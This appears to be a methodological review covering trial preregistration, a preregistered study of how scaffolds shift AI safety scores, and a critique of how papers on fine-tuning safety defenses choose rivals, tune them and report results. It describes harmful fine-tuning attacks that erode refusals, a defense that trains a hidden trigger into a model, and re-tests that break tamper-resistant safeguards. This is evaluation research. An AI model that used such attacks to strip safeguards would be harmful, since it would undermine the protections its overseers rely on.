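Registration can discourage outcome switching only if somebody compares the published article with the plan. Goldacre and colleagues did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. They used a protocol from before the trial when they could find one, and otherwise used the register. One researcher extracted the outcomes, another checked them, and a senior colleague then repeated the extraction. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours. If the investigators had declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported.

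Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that needed correction. The investigators had planned 97 primary outcomes and correctly reported 74 of them, or 76%. They demoted four others to secondary outcomes and left out 19. They reported only 55% of their 818 planned secondary outcomes, and they added 365 outcomes without saying they were new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Both said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, but they printed many unplanned ones. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship", because plans can be wrong. That is true, but the reporting rules already allow investigators to change a bad plan as long as they disclose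 the change. Goldacre and colleagues did this in their own study, adding two outcomes at the end and labeling them as additions.

These counts don't measure how much bias the switching caused. The team didn't judge whether each change made a treatment look better, and some of the discrepancies were probably harmless. An earlier review they cite found eight studies of this question, in which switching favored significant results in half the trials. The reviewers thought the true figure was probably higher, since they often couldn't see the unreported outcomes. COMPare also had no group of trials without plans, so it can't show whether registration reduces switching. But nobody could have found these discrepancies if the investigators hadn't recorded their plans.

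Goldacre and colleagues took their standard from CONSORT, a guideline for reporting randomized trials that 585 journals endorsed. Under the version they used, authors had to define their planned outcomes completely and report any later changes, with reasons. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is an updated version with a 30-item checklist. Authors now also have to say where to find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan. A companion guideline, SPIRIT, also updated in 2025, sets out what investigators should put in the protocol before a trial starts.

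A journal's endorsement of CONSORT is little guarantee that its papers follow the guidelines. All five journals in COMPare were on CONSORT's list of endorsers, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it had never required authors to comply.

### The debate in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have at least as much freedom as clinical investigators. They can choose the model, the dataset, the judge, the rival methods and when to stop training, often after seeing results for several options of each. In *Preregistering NLP Research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) argued that NLP researchers should write down their plans and expected findings before they begin a study. They drafted separate sets of questions for different kinds of study. They also favored registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan and a journal agrees to publish the study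 whatever the results.

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) made a similar case in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*. One of their concerns was that researchers unintentionally reuse test data, which are meant to show how a model performs on examples not used to build it. Suppose researchers test 50 versions of a model on the same 1,000 questions, and each version has a true accuracy of 80%. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best one will score about 83% by luck. Hofman and colleagues proposed a short registration template for predictive models and studied it with machine-learning researchers.

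Developers of new methods don't need to register the exploratory stage of their work, when they don't yet know what they will end up building. Hsu and colleagues, for example, had to experiment to learn how many layers SafeLoRA should project in each model. Developers can explore as much as they like with one group of models and questions, then freeze the method and register the comparison they will run on others. Drug companies similarly do years of laboratory research and small trials before the large, decisive trial. Developers do have to keep some models and data untouched until the final comparison.

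It is harder to stop researchers from registering a study after they already know the results. Nobody can secretly finish a five-year heart trial and then register it as a new one. A fine-tuning run may take only an afternoon, so a researcher could try many comparisons and register only the ones that came out well. The registration date would be genuine, but the plan would not prevent selective reporting. Repeating the runs with new seeds would remove the luck of the original runs, but the researcher would still have picked the models and datasets that suited the method.

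One partial remedy is for another group to run the final comparison. Another is for the researchers to commit, when they register, to using a model or a set of questions that doesn't exist yet. Registered reports also help, because reviewers can ask for conditions that the researchers didn't choose. These arrangements take time, and even the quickest depends on a suitable new model coming out.

Researchers could also cite registration as a sign of rigor while nobody checks whether they followed their plans. COMPare's results suggest that something like this has happened in medicine. A plan can also be too vague to rule anything out. "We will measure safety," for example, would leave open the choice of questions, judge and cutoff. Registration can still be useful, but plans should be detailed and someone should check them. The objection about exploratory work is weak when researchers compare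 finished methods, since by then they know what they are testing.

### A registered study of AI safety

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, preregistered a large evaluation of whether scaffolds change models' safety scores, and published a list of departures from the plan. A scaffold is a program that calls a model several times and combines the answers. Developers usually measure safety by sending a question straight to the model, but in products the model often runs inside a scaffold.

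The study compared direct questioning with three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model reasons step by step and can use simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the answer and the first may revise it. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has separate calls answer them, and combines the results. Gringras tested six models on questions about social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user thinks) and whether they refuse the right requests.

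Before collecting data, Gringras posted the hypotheses, the main statistical model, the scoring rules and an equivalence margin of ±2 percentage points on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research plans. Gringras justified the margin by saying that 2 points is the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. Gringras collected 62,808 answers and analyzed 60,112. Most of the excluded answers came from the wrong version of Google's Gemini, and most of the rest were empty.

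A program scored 81% of the answers by comparing the chosen letter with an answer key. A language model judged the rest after software removed signs of which model and scaffold had produced them. This blinding keeps the judge from favoring one of the set-ups.

The registered plan contained a serious mistake. The 500 questions Gringras had chosen to measure sycophancy actually tested factual knowledge about AI. One asked whether the model uses self-attention, a standard component of language models. After starting to collect data with these questions, Gringras filed an addendum to the registration with 500 new ones, in which a user expresses an opinion and the model can agree or disagree. Gringras kept the original questions as a control, to see whether scaffolds disrupt factual recall. No scaffold significantly reduced accuracy on them.

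Without a registration, Gringras could have swapped the questions and not said so, and the paper would have looked tidier. Readers may want to give the sycophancy results a little less weight because the addendum came so late. The finding that map-reduce lowers scores also held in analyses that left sycophancy out.

Gringras tested whether each scaffold was equivalent to direct questioning, using 90% confidence intervals. This common convention allows a 5% risk of error on each side, compared with 2.5% in the drug trials above. With all the questions pooled, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the safety score by 0.8 points (intervals −1.19 to −0.30 and −1.37 to −0.28, respectively). Both effects were statistically significant but too small to matter by the registered standard. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points.

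The results look different when we consider each benchmark separately. The table gives the differences in percentage points with their 90% intervals, and an asterisk marks equivalence.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | −0.21 (−0.72 to 0.31)* | −7.55 (−8.58 to −6.48) | −8.31 (−9.16 to −7.52) |
| Sycophancy | 0.28 (−1.13 to 1.70)* | 2.06 (0.85 to 3.31) | 0.24 (−1.54 to 2.07) |
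| Truthfulness | 0.63 (−0.06 to 1.29)* | 4.13 (3.20 to 5.12) | −19.35 (−20.54 to −18.14) |
| Refusing the right requests | −5.24 (−6.39 to −4.13) | −0.48 (−1.24 to 0.28)* | 6.68 (5.04 to 8.35) |

Only four of the 12 comparisons are equivalent. The multi-agent scaffold made answers to the bias questions much worse and answers to the truthfulness questions better, and these effects largely cancelled out in the pooled score. A developer who saw only that score would have concluded that adding a critic hardly changes anything. A pooled score could also hide that a defense protects against one type of harmful request but weakens refusals of another.

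The number of comparisons in the table that count as equivalent depends heavily on the margin. It would have been one with a margin of 1 point, five with 3 points and six with 5 points. The result for map-reduce on sycophancy misses the registered margin by 0.07 points. A researcher free to choose the margin afterwards could have picked 2.5 points and announced that map-reduce leaves sycophancy unchanged. This would have been badly misleading, because the average hides large differences between models. Under map-reduce, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4.

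Gringras had also registered a language model as the judge of refusals, but an earlier version of the paper relied on keywords instead. Returning to the registered method showed that the keyword scores had created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. On one measure, an apparent drop of 14.2 points for DeepSeek became a rise of 3.6 points. Registering a judge stops researchers from trying several and keeping the one whose results they like, though it doesn't make the judge accurate.

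The study departed from its plan in several ways. Gringras used a different statistical model, added a sixth language model, and ran far fewer alternative analyses than planned. A configuration error limited scaffolded answers to half the intended length. Gringras registered a follow-up experiment separately and promised new questions for it, but all 600 questions had already appeared in the main study. Gringras didn't run the registered tests on the follow-up data and reports the results only descriptively. Only one of four registered predictions about individual benchmarks came true.

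Most evaluations probably contain similar changes, which readers never hear about because there is no plan to compare with, so none of this makes the study unusually careless. Registration also did not remove one important weakness, which is that Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. When Opus is excluded, the drop under map-reduce remains but shrinks to 5.6 points, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer significant. Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the work with software built using a different model.

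### How other researchers choose and report margins

In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) studied models that choose among options supplied by other software and attach a probability to each. They also used a 2-point margin for accuracy, but they had registered it for only one criterion and then kept it for later comparisons. They based the margin on the precision of their measurements. With 2,000 questions and an accuracy near 95%, the confidence interval extends about one point either way, and they considered 2 points the smallest margin they could test.

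This is close to choosing a margin to make the trial affordable, which the European Medicines Agency rejects. A loss of 2 points may be trivial for software that sorts customer emails and unacceptable for software that approves payments. Brom and Weigang acknowledge this problem and advise using a smaller margin where mistakes would be serious. Gringras's reason is better in principle because it concerns decisions, but the paper includes no calculation to show why a loss of 2 points would affect a decision and a loss of 1 point wouldn't.

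Brom and Weigang list 14 claims with the status of each, which makes it unusually clear which ones they planned. For the two confirmatory claims, they registered the criterion in advance. For seven more, they wrote the analysis before the runs but still treat the results as exploratory. They decided on three others after seeing data or without registering them, and the last two are measurements without a test. One of the two confirmatory claims is that a retraining method failed to meet its registered criterion. The list makes it easy to see that most of the paper consists of leads for further work.

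Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, show why a small difference isn't enough to establish equivalence. They shifted a model's internal activations to make it more or less willing to take harmful actions with software tools. They computed the shift from examples labeled using either the model's own behavior or that of a compressed copy. They conclude that the two versions of the shift act alike, with effects at most 1.8 points apart, but they also state that their main comparisons establish neither equivalence nor an advantage for one version. These statements are compatible because 1.8 points is only the gap between estimates. The final test had just 40 scenarios, many closely related, so the confidence interval around that gap could easily be wide.

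Researchers who haven't fixed a margin in advance can add one later and label it as late, so that readers treat it as a description of the data. They can also report the smallest margin at which the result would still count as equivalent. If the 90% interval runs from L to U, this margin is the larger of |L| and |U|. In Gringras's pooled results, it is 1.19 points for ReAct and 1.37 for the multi-agent scaffold. For map-reduce on truthfulness, it is 20.54.

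Reporting the tightest margin that a result would meet lets readers apply their own standards, whether they would accept a loss of 1 point or 3. It also leaves researchers no margin to adjust in their own favor. But they can still call any number small once they have seen it, so it makes sense to register a margin in advance as well. The registered margin then determines the verdict, and the tightest margin shows how close it was, as with the 2.07 points for map-reduce on sycophancy.

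### How rare registration is in AI safety

Gringras calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, though this is an impression rather than a count. One exception is another registered study by Gringras, *IatroBench* (2026), which found that five models gave less information about a medical case when the question came from a patient than from a doctor.

Gringras's two studies examined how existing models behave. Inventors of a defense, by contrast, want their own method to win, and they usually pick the rival methods, the questions and the judge. If they registered a plan before the final comparison, readers could see which of those choices they had made before they knew the results.

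## What defense papers compare, measure and leave unreported

Readers of a defense paper usually have no registered plan to check it against, so they must judge the comparison from the paper alone. Five papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate how much readers can learn that way. Each proposes a new defense and tests it against others, and together they cover defenses that act before, during and after fine-tuning. Because the sample is illustrative rather than systematic, it can't show how common any practice is.

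### Five recent defenses

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses a special form of safety alignment and gives suspicious examples less weight during fine-tuning. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the base model's weights from the aligned model's, as SafeLoRA does, but uses the result during training to penalize updates that point in other directions. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) presents WSR-Tune, which rewrites each weight matrix in new coordinates based on the model's activations when it refuses harmful prompts. It then freezes the 10% of coordinates that matter most for refusing and trains the rest.

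*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores each example in a harmless training set by how far its answer would push the model's activations toward compliance, then drops the highest-scoring examples. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) searches for a small change to the weights that makes harmful answers as unlikely as possible, and adds it after fine-tuning.

Defense papers often compare against the same few older methods. Booster trains the model during alignment to learn as little as possible from a step of harmful training. Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety examples, and limits how far the weights can drift. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the customer's data, and SEAL trains a ranking model to remove risky examples.

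Most of the papers measure utility on some of the same tasks. In SST2 the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, in AGNEWS it sorts news articles by topic, and in GSM8K it solves school mathematics problems. AlpacaEval contains open-ended requests, and GPT-4 judges whether the model's answer is better than a reference answer.

The table covers four of the papers. Panacea's set-up is close enough to Antibody's that it doesn't need its own column.

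| | Antibody | AsFT | WSR-Tune | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals, besides no defense | Vaccine, Booster, Lisa; Booster and Lisa combined (appendix) | Lisa (two versions), SafeInstr, BEA, SafeLoRA | SafeInstr, Resta, SEAL, AsFT, Lisa, SafeDelta, SN-Tune, RSN-Tune; SafeLoRA and SaLoRA (appendix) | random selection, Llama Guard, LARF, Bi-Anchoring, SEAL, GradSafe |
| Who tuned the rivals, and how | inventors of Antibody; no search described | inventors of AsFT; no search described | inventors of WSR-Tune; one listed setting per rival | inventors of DataShield; no search described |
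| Models | Llama-2, Qwen-2, Gemma-2 | Llama-2, Llama-3, Qwen-2, Gemma-2 | Llama-2 (two sizes), Llama-3.1, Llama-3.2, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 | Llama-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5 |
| Fine-tuning data | four tasks, 0–25% harmful | the same four tasks, mostly 0–20% harmful | mathematics, medicine, science and news; harmless | Alpaca and Dolly; harmless |
| Safety test | 699 prompts | number of prompts not stated | AdvBench, asked directly and through three jailbreak methods | three benchmarks |
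| Judge | BeaverTails moderation model | the same, with Llama Guard 3 as a check | refusal phrases, with WildGuard as a check | Llama Guard 3 |
| Utility test | accuracy; win rate on 105 AlpacaEval items | accuracy; AlpacaEval | accuracy | none |
| Seeds | three; one for AlpacaEval | not stated | one | three draws for random selection; otherwise not stated |
| Intervals or tests for the comparison | none | none | none in the main results | none |
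| Primary endpoint | none | none | none, but a combined "Overall" score | none |
| Limit on utility loss | none | none | none | none |

All four teams conclude that their method is better than its rivals, but none names the outcome that should decide this, states how much loss of utility would be too much, or reports intervals (last three rows). Without intervals, readers can't tell how much of a lead might be due to chance.

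### Inherited rivals and tests

Antibody and Panacea have nearly the same experimental design. Both train rank-32 adapters on Llama-2-7B, use the same four tasks, and use test sets of the same sizes, including a small one of 105 AlpacaEval items. (Panacea's list of sizes assigns 1,000 items to AlpacaEval, but that dataset has only 805, so the list is probably out of order.) Both designs draw on earlier work by Tiansheng Huang, who is first author of the Vaccine, Booster and Lisa papers and a co-author of Panacea. Vaccine, Booster and Lisa are also the only published defenses that Antibody's main tables compare it with.

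Reusing an earlier paper's design saves work and makes results easier to compare, but it can also pass on mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues found that earlier papers had used overlapping sets of harmful examples for alignment, the attack and evaluation. A defense could therefore do well partly because the model had already seen the test questions. They built three separate sets, an improvement that later papers should copy.

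Reusing baselines from earlier papers also leaves some methods uncompared. Of the ten possible pairs among the five new methods, only one was tested directly, when Kim and colleagues included AsFT. Nobody tested Antibody against Panacea, although the two teams could have used almost the same code and data. Nguyen and colleagues describe how Antibody differs from SEAL and from a defense called CTRAP, but they didn't run either. They also left out methods that restrict which weights can change, because they consider these complementary. That may be true, but a provider with a limited budget still has to choose between Antibody and those methods.

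Papers can also leave out a competing method because the researchers didn't know about it. To their credit, Wang and colleagues write that they discovered an earlier method, Security Vectors, while preparing the final version of their paper. It uses a similar idea, and they explain the differences, but they don't list it as a baseline.

Even a rival that several papers share may perform very differently in each. Three of the teams tested Lisa on GSM8K with adapters on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model:

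| Tested by | Harmful score, undefended | Harmful score, Lisa | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 23.94% | 5.86% | 10.90% | 9.23% |
| Yang and colleagues | 56.00% | 16.00% | 23.80% | 19.40% |
| Kim and colleagues | 25.86% | 9.95% | 36.16% | 14.40% |

The safety results roughly agree. Lisa removed between 62% and 76% of the harm. But it also reduced accuracy relative to the undefended model, by 15% in the first set-up, 18% in the second and 60% in the third. A new method that kept most of the undefended model's accuracy would look only slightly better than Lisa in the first paper and far better in the third. The training data and settings differed too much to say which figure best represents Lisa.

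### Who tunes the rivals

In each of the five papers, the researchers who proposed the new defense also ran the defenses it was compared with. They know their own method well and have a strong incentive to find settings that suit it. They have less incentive to do this for the other methods, even if they mean to be fair.

Suppose two defenses are equally good, and chance variation between runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If researchers try five equivalent settings of their own method and keep the best result, that result will beat a single run of the rival by about 1.7 points on average. None of these papers reports how many settings the researchers tried for each method, so readers cannot calculate this bias.

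Kim and colleagues come closest to good practice. They list the main setting of every rival defense, so other researchers can check or repeat the runs, but they give only one value for each. For example, they use a similarity threshold of 0.3 for SafeLoRA on every model, even though its inventors found that the right amount of projection varies between models.

Wang and colleagues give every method the same learning rate and number of epochs, which is only partly fair because the choice of learning rate can decide the ranking. Yang and colleagues found that SafeInstr and BEA, which trains a hidden trigger for refusals into the model, worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates, while AsFT worked over a wider one. That wider range is an advantage for users who can't test many values, but it doesn't show how the methods would compare if each used its best settings.

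Some baseline defenses did worse than no defense. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on Llama-2, the average harmful score over SST2, AGNEWS and GSM8K was 35.8% with Vaccine and 31.6% without a defense. Kim and colleagues got 30.75% with SaLoRA and 25.86% with ordinary LoRA, although SaLoRA had done far better in its inventors' own tests. Either these defenses fail outside the conditions their inventors chose, or the later teams ran them poorly. Either way, beating them is weak evidence for a new method.

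An experiment in the appendix to *Antibody* suggests that Booster, too, could have done better. A fixed setting controls how strongly Booster guards against harmful training. When Nguyen and colleagues let this strength adjust at every step, as Antibody does, Booster's harmful score on AGNEWS fell from 15.88% to 8.97%. They reasonably present this as evidence for their adjustable version, but it also means that Booster's results depend heavily on this setting, and the paper doesn't describe a search for the best fixed value. Antibody scored 1.24% on the same task, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap without closing it.

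### Many outcomes and no primary endpoint

Yang and colleagues vary the share of harmful data, the number of examples, the source of the harmful data, the task and the model. Their five main tables contain 18 conditions once duplicates are removed, each with a harmful score and an accuracy. AsFT has the lowest harmful score in 12 of them and ties for the lowest in one. In the other five, SafeLoRA or Lisa has a lower score. AsFT is both the safest and the most accurate method in only five of the 18 conditions.

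AsFT has a good record and would win under most choices of primary endpoint, but the size of its lead depends on the choice. On AGNEWS, its average harmful score over five shares of harmful data is 4.08%, compared with 6.76% for SafeLoRA. SafeLoRA's disadvantage comes from one condition, with 20% harmful data, in which its score jumps to 20.00%. Over the other four, SafeLoRA averages 3.45% and AsFT 3.60%. More seeds would show whether SafeLoRA breaks down when a fifth of the data is harmful or just had one unlucky run.

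Nearly all the harmful scores in *AsFT* are multiples of 0.4 points, as a test with 250 prompts would produce. If the test did use 250 prompts, the difference between AsFT's 4.0% and SafeLoRA's 5.6% in the default condition comes from four answers. Treating the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 5.3 points in AsFT's favor to 2.1 points in SafeLoRA's. AsFT's higher accuracy, 84.3% compared with SafeLoRA's 81.2%, may matter more to users.

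A defense's reported improvement also depends on which rival it is compared with. According to its abstract, AsFT reduces harmful behavior by up to 7.60% and improves task performance by 3.44%. These figures match its average lead over SafeLoRA across the four tasks, in percentage points. In the same comparison, one version of Lisa was safer and more accurate on average than SafeLoRA, and AsFT's lead over that version was only 3.90 points in safety and 2.61 in accuracy.

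Kim and colleagues reduce the problem by combining safety and utility into one number:

Overall = (fall in harmful score) + (change in accuracy).

The paper's score combines harm and accuracy, both in percentage points, and the main comparison measures both against full fine-tuning without a defense. A single score makes it harder to switch between outcomes, and anyone can criticize the formula. But it treats one point of harm as equal to one point of accuracy, and the paper doesn't justify this weighting.

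The weight given to harm relative to accuracy makes little difference on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where WSR-Tune scores +11.70 and the next best method +5.97. It matters more on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where WSR-Tune scores +5.24 and Lisa +4.96. If a point of harm counted 1.2 times as much as a point of accuracy, Lisa would score +6.1 and WSR-Tune +6.0.

A lead of 0.28 points from a single seed would mean little anyway. Kim and colleagues tested six versions of WSR-Tune on Llama-2 that differed only in the source or amount of safety data, and the Overall scores ranged from +10.81 to +14.47. The best version used only a quarter of the usual data to choose the coordinates, which suggests that chance played a part.

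The choice of undefended arm matters even more. On Llama-3.1, full fine-tuning gave a harmful score of 9.28% and an accuracy of 12.12% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Undefended LoRA gave 5.82% and 25.30%, according to an appendix table. If it were scored against full fine-tuning with the same formula, undefended LoRA would get +16.64, more than three times WSR-Tune's score. It would also beat WSR-Tune on Llama-3.2, with a score of +3.70 compared with +3.11, but not on the two Llama-2 models.

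Kim and colleagues calculate the LoRA results relative to a separate LoRA baseline, which makes sense for measuring what each defense adds. But Lisa and AsFT also used LoRA, and the main table compares them with full fine-tuning. If AsFT were compared with undefended LoRA instead, its Overall score would rise from −5.95 to +4.14 on Llama-2-7B and fall from −0.54 to −17.18 on Llama-3.1.

### How much accuracy is "comparable"

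Wang and colleagues ask how to restore a model's safety "without hurting downstream performance too much". When they added random noise to a fine-tuned model, its harmful score fell, but so did its accuracy, which was only 0.7% with the strongest noise. Their paper describes Panacea's performance as "competitive" because its average accuracy was the second best. That rank doesn't set a limit on acceptable loss, since the second-best method could be 1 point behind the best or 20.

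Nguyen and colleagues call Antibody's performance "competitive" on both GSM8K and AlpacaEval. It trailed Booster by 1.2 points on GSM8K and 7.1 points on AlpacaEval, and a customer might accept the first gap but not the second.

Kim and colleagues formally describe WSR-Tune's goal as the best task performance for which the loss on safety examples rises by no more than ε. This limit has the form of a non-inferiority margin, applied to safety instead of utility. However, the method never uses ε. It freezes a fixed 10% of the coordinates, regardless of how much the safety loss rises.

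Zhang and colleagues don't measure utility. After they fine-tuned Llama-3 on the 1,000 Dolly examples that DataShield ranked safest, the share of harmful requests it answered on one benchmark fell from 12.75% to 2.00%. These examples were mostly tasks such as classification and answering questions about a supplied text, and their answers were much shorter than those in the examples DataShield ranked riskiest. A model trained on them might become safer but worse at explaining things. The researchers acknowledge the problem of keeping data both safe and useful but don't solve it.

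Zhang and colleagues' more realistic experiment removed the riskiest fifth of 10,000 examples. For Llama-3 and Dolly, the harmful score on the same benchmark dropped 19 points, from 79% to 60%, which they say is still far worse than the original model. Without a utility test, a customer can't tell whether removing those examples also made the model less useful.

### Antibody in detail

Antibody is a useful case because it does more than most defense papers to ensure a sound comparison. It uses three seeds for most experiments, keeps its datasets separate, and reports computing requirements, weaknesses and results that don't favor its method.

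Its second stage works on small batches of training examples. For each prompt, the model compares the probability of the answer in the training data with that of a standard refusal:

r = log [p(training answer | prompt) / p(refusal | prompt)].

An aligned model should assign a higher probability to refusal when the prompt is harmful, which makes r low. Each example's weight is e^r divided by the sum of e^r over the batch. In a batch of two with r = 2 for a harmless example and r = −1 for a harmful one, the weights are 95% and 5%, so the model learns almost entirely from the harmless one. The first stage prepares the model so that r stays low for harmful examples even after some harmful training.

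The default test mixes 20% harmful examples into the customer's data. On Llama-2-7B, it gave these results:

| Method | Harmful score, average of SST2, AGNEWS and GSM8K | Harmful score, AlpacaEval | Win rate, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 31.60% | 39.48% | 61.43% |
| Vaccine | 35.83% | 55.94% | 54.33% |
| Lisa | 16.58% | 11.44% | 57.62% |
| Booster | 13.08% | 36.91% | 65.24% |
| Antibody | 1.32% | 24.18% | 58.10% |

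Antibody is by far the safest method on the first three tasks. On AlpacaEval, however, it gave about 169 harmful answers to the 699 prompts, while Lisa gave about 80. The difference is 12.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 9 to 17, so the choice of prompts alone doesn't explain it. But each method had only one training run on this task, and the interval doesn't include variation between runs.

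AlpacaEval is also the task most like ordinary chatbot use, so a provider might reasonably have made it the primary endpoint, in which case Lisa would have won on safety. Nguyen and colleagues instead emphasize the average harmful score over all four tasks, which is 7.04% for Antibody and 15.29% for Lisa. They conclude from this comparison that only Antibody both defends successfully and adapts well to different tasks, but its harmful score of 24% on one of the four is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

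The utility result on AlpacaEval is much less certain. Antibody won 58.1% of 105 comparisons. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives

58.1 ± 1.96 × √(58.1 × 41.9 / 105) = 58.1 ± 9.4,

or about 49% to 68%. The interval contains the win rates of every other method in the table. For the 7.1-point gap between Antibody and Booster, the interval runs from about 20 points in Booster's favor to 6 points in Antibody's. The data therefore can't show that Antibody is "competitive" with Booster unless a loss of 20 points would be acceptable. Comparing the two methods' answers item by item could narrow this interval somewhat, but the paper gives only the totals.

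A confidence interval of 2 points either way would take about 2,340 items, more than AlpacaEval contains. Nguyen and colleagues ran a single seed on AlpacaEval to save money on GPT-4's judgments, which is understandable, but they could have described the result as uncertain. For the other tasks, they report averages over three seeds without the spread, so readers can't tell how much the results varied.

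Each published rival in the main tables acts at one stage, while Antibody acts at two. An appendix contains a better-matched comparison, in which the researchers aligned the model with Booster and then fine-tuned it with Lisa. These are the averages over SST2, AGNEWS and GSM8K:

| Model | Harmful score, Booster and Lisa | Harmful score, Antibody | Accuracy, Booster and Lisa | Accuracy, Antibody |
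|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.84% | 1.32% | 62.57% | 65.24% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 1.67% | 0.72% | 82.98% | 82.95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.72% | 4.71% | 78.71% | 79.16% |
| Average | 2.08% | 2.25% | 74.75% | 75.78% |

Antibody is much better than Booster or Lisa alone, but averaged over the three models, combining those two older methods is about as safe as Antibody and about 1 point less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the combination may be more robust in some cases, but they leave this out of the abstract and the main tables, so a reader who stopped before the appendix would greatly overestimate what Antibody adds.

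Tuning may also have helped Antibody slightly. The researchers tried five strengths for one part of the alignment stage, which gave harmful scores on GSM8K from 1.24% to 4.44%, and the main results use the strength that gave 1.24%. The paper describes separate data for alignment, attack and evaluation, but none for choosing settings, so the test prompts may have influenced the choice. Even the worst of the five would have beaten Lisa's 5.86%, so tuning doesn't explain Antibody's lead over the single methods, but it could matter in the much closer comparison with Booster and Lisa combined.

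### What a paper's text can show

A careful reader can find missing confidence intervals, missing rival defenses, important results that appear only in an appendix, and sometimes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested SEAL by training models on the 1,000 examples it ranked riskiest and, separately, on the 1,000 it ranked safest. The harmfulness scores in the two tables are identical in 16 of 18 cases. Separate training runs would almost never agree so closely, so the same results probably appear twice. If so, one of the tables doesn't contain a real test of SEAL.

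Another table in the same paper has a similar problem. Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 have identical scores on all three benchmarks when Dolly is filtered with GradSafe. Llama-3's scores with Bi-Anchoring also match Qwen-2.5's scores without filtering. Someone may have copied six numbers into the wrong rows, but only the researchers can confirm it.

Yang and colleagues give the accuracy of one version of Lisa as 73.5% in four tables and 63.8% in a fifth, for what seems to be the same condition. The discrepancy doesn't change AsFT's ranking, and readers could find it only because the researchers published so many of their results.

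### What it can't show

Readers can't tell from a paper which experiments its authors ran and left out. Nguyen and colleagues report results for Booster combined with Lisa on three tasks but not on AlpacaEval, where Lisa did best and Antibody did worst. They may never have run that test, since they had already mentioned AlpacaEval's cost and also left it out of their experiments on Qwen and Gemma. But the published table would look the same if a team had run the test and dropped it because they disliked the result.

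In their main comparison, Kim and colleagues fine-tune the Llama-2 models on GSM8K and the Llama-3 models on MATH. They might have chosen the harder problems for the stronger models before starting, or tried both datasets and kept the pairings that suited WSR-Tune. The results don't support one explanation over the other, and it would be unfair to assume the worse one.

Defense papers don't have registered plans like those that Goldacre and colleagues used in medicine, so nobody can calculate what share of the planned results is missing. Statisticians can sometimes detect missing studies by checking whether small, imprecise studies report larger effects than precise ones, but this requires a standard error for each result, which defense papers don't report.

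All five teams link to their code, which other researchers can use to repeat the reported experiments. A repository could also contain hints of unreported experiments, such as settings for a dataset that the paper never mentions. These would suggest that someone had planned another experiment, but they wouldn't show whether it was run or what it found, and a team can easily delete such files before publishing.

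All five papers favor their own methods, but that isn't evidence of selective reporting either. Researchers whose defense loses to Booster or Lisa will usually improve it or give up, and few would write a paper about it. Published defenses would therefore nearly always win their own comparisons, even if every team reported every experiment it ran on the final version.

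## Independent re-tests of published defenses

Developers rarely publish a comparison that their own defense loses, so tests by other people are more informative. Outside testers also have incentives, since breaking a well-known defense attracts more attention than confirming that it works, but they have no reason to make the test easy. One team has re-tested two defenses using the developers' own code, and another has tested many models and defenses against the same set of attacks.

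### Two defenses for open weights

In 2024, two teams published defenses meant to survive deliberate retraining of open weights. *Representation Noising*, by Domenic Rosati and colleagues, presents RepNoise, which trains a model until its internal activations on harmful text resemble random noise. After fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples, the defended Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused more than 90% of harmful questions. Rosati and colleagues claimed protection only against attacks that used the same kind of data the defense had trained on, and warned that high learning rates could break it.

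The other defense is TAR (tamper attack resistance), from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* by Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model's weights so that the attacks make little progress. Its main version tries to remove knowledge that would help someone build weapons, so the measure of harm is accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of such knowledge, rather than the share of harmful requests answered. A model that guesses gets about 25% of WMDP's 1,273 biosecurity questions right. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 28 attacks and reported resistance for up to 5,000 training steps.

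Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested RepNoise and TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They chose these defenses because the paper introducing each one states which attacks it should survive and when it fails. They mostly stayed within those limits, so they were testing what the inventors had claimed.

### The same attack, five times

Qi and colleagues re-tested RepNoise using its inventors' saved weights, code, data, settings and harmfulness judge. Their only change was to shuffle the training examples and run each attack five times with different seeds. The original code presented the examples in a fixed order and always chose the most probable next word, so every run gave the same result.

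The published scores fell within the range of the new scores, and the team could reproduce them with shuffling turned off. But at two of the three learning rates, the defended model in the worst of the five runs was almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack.

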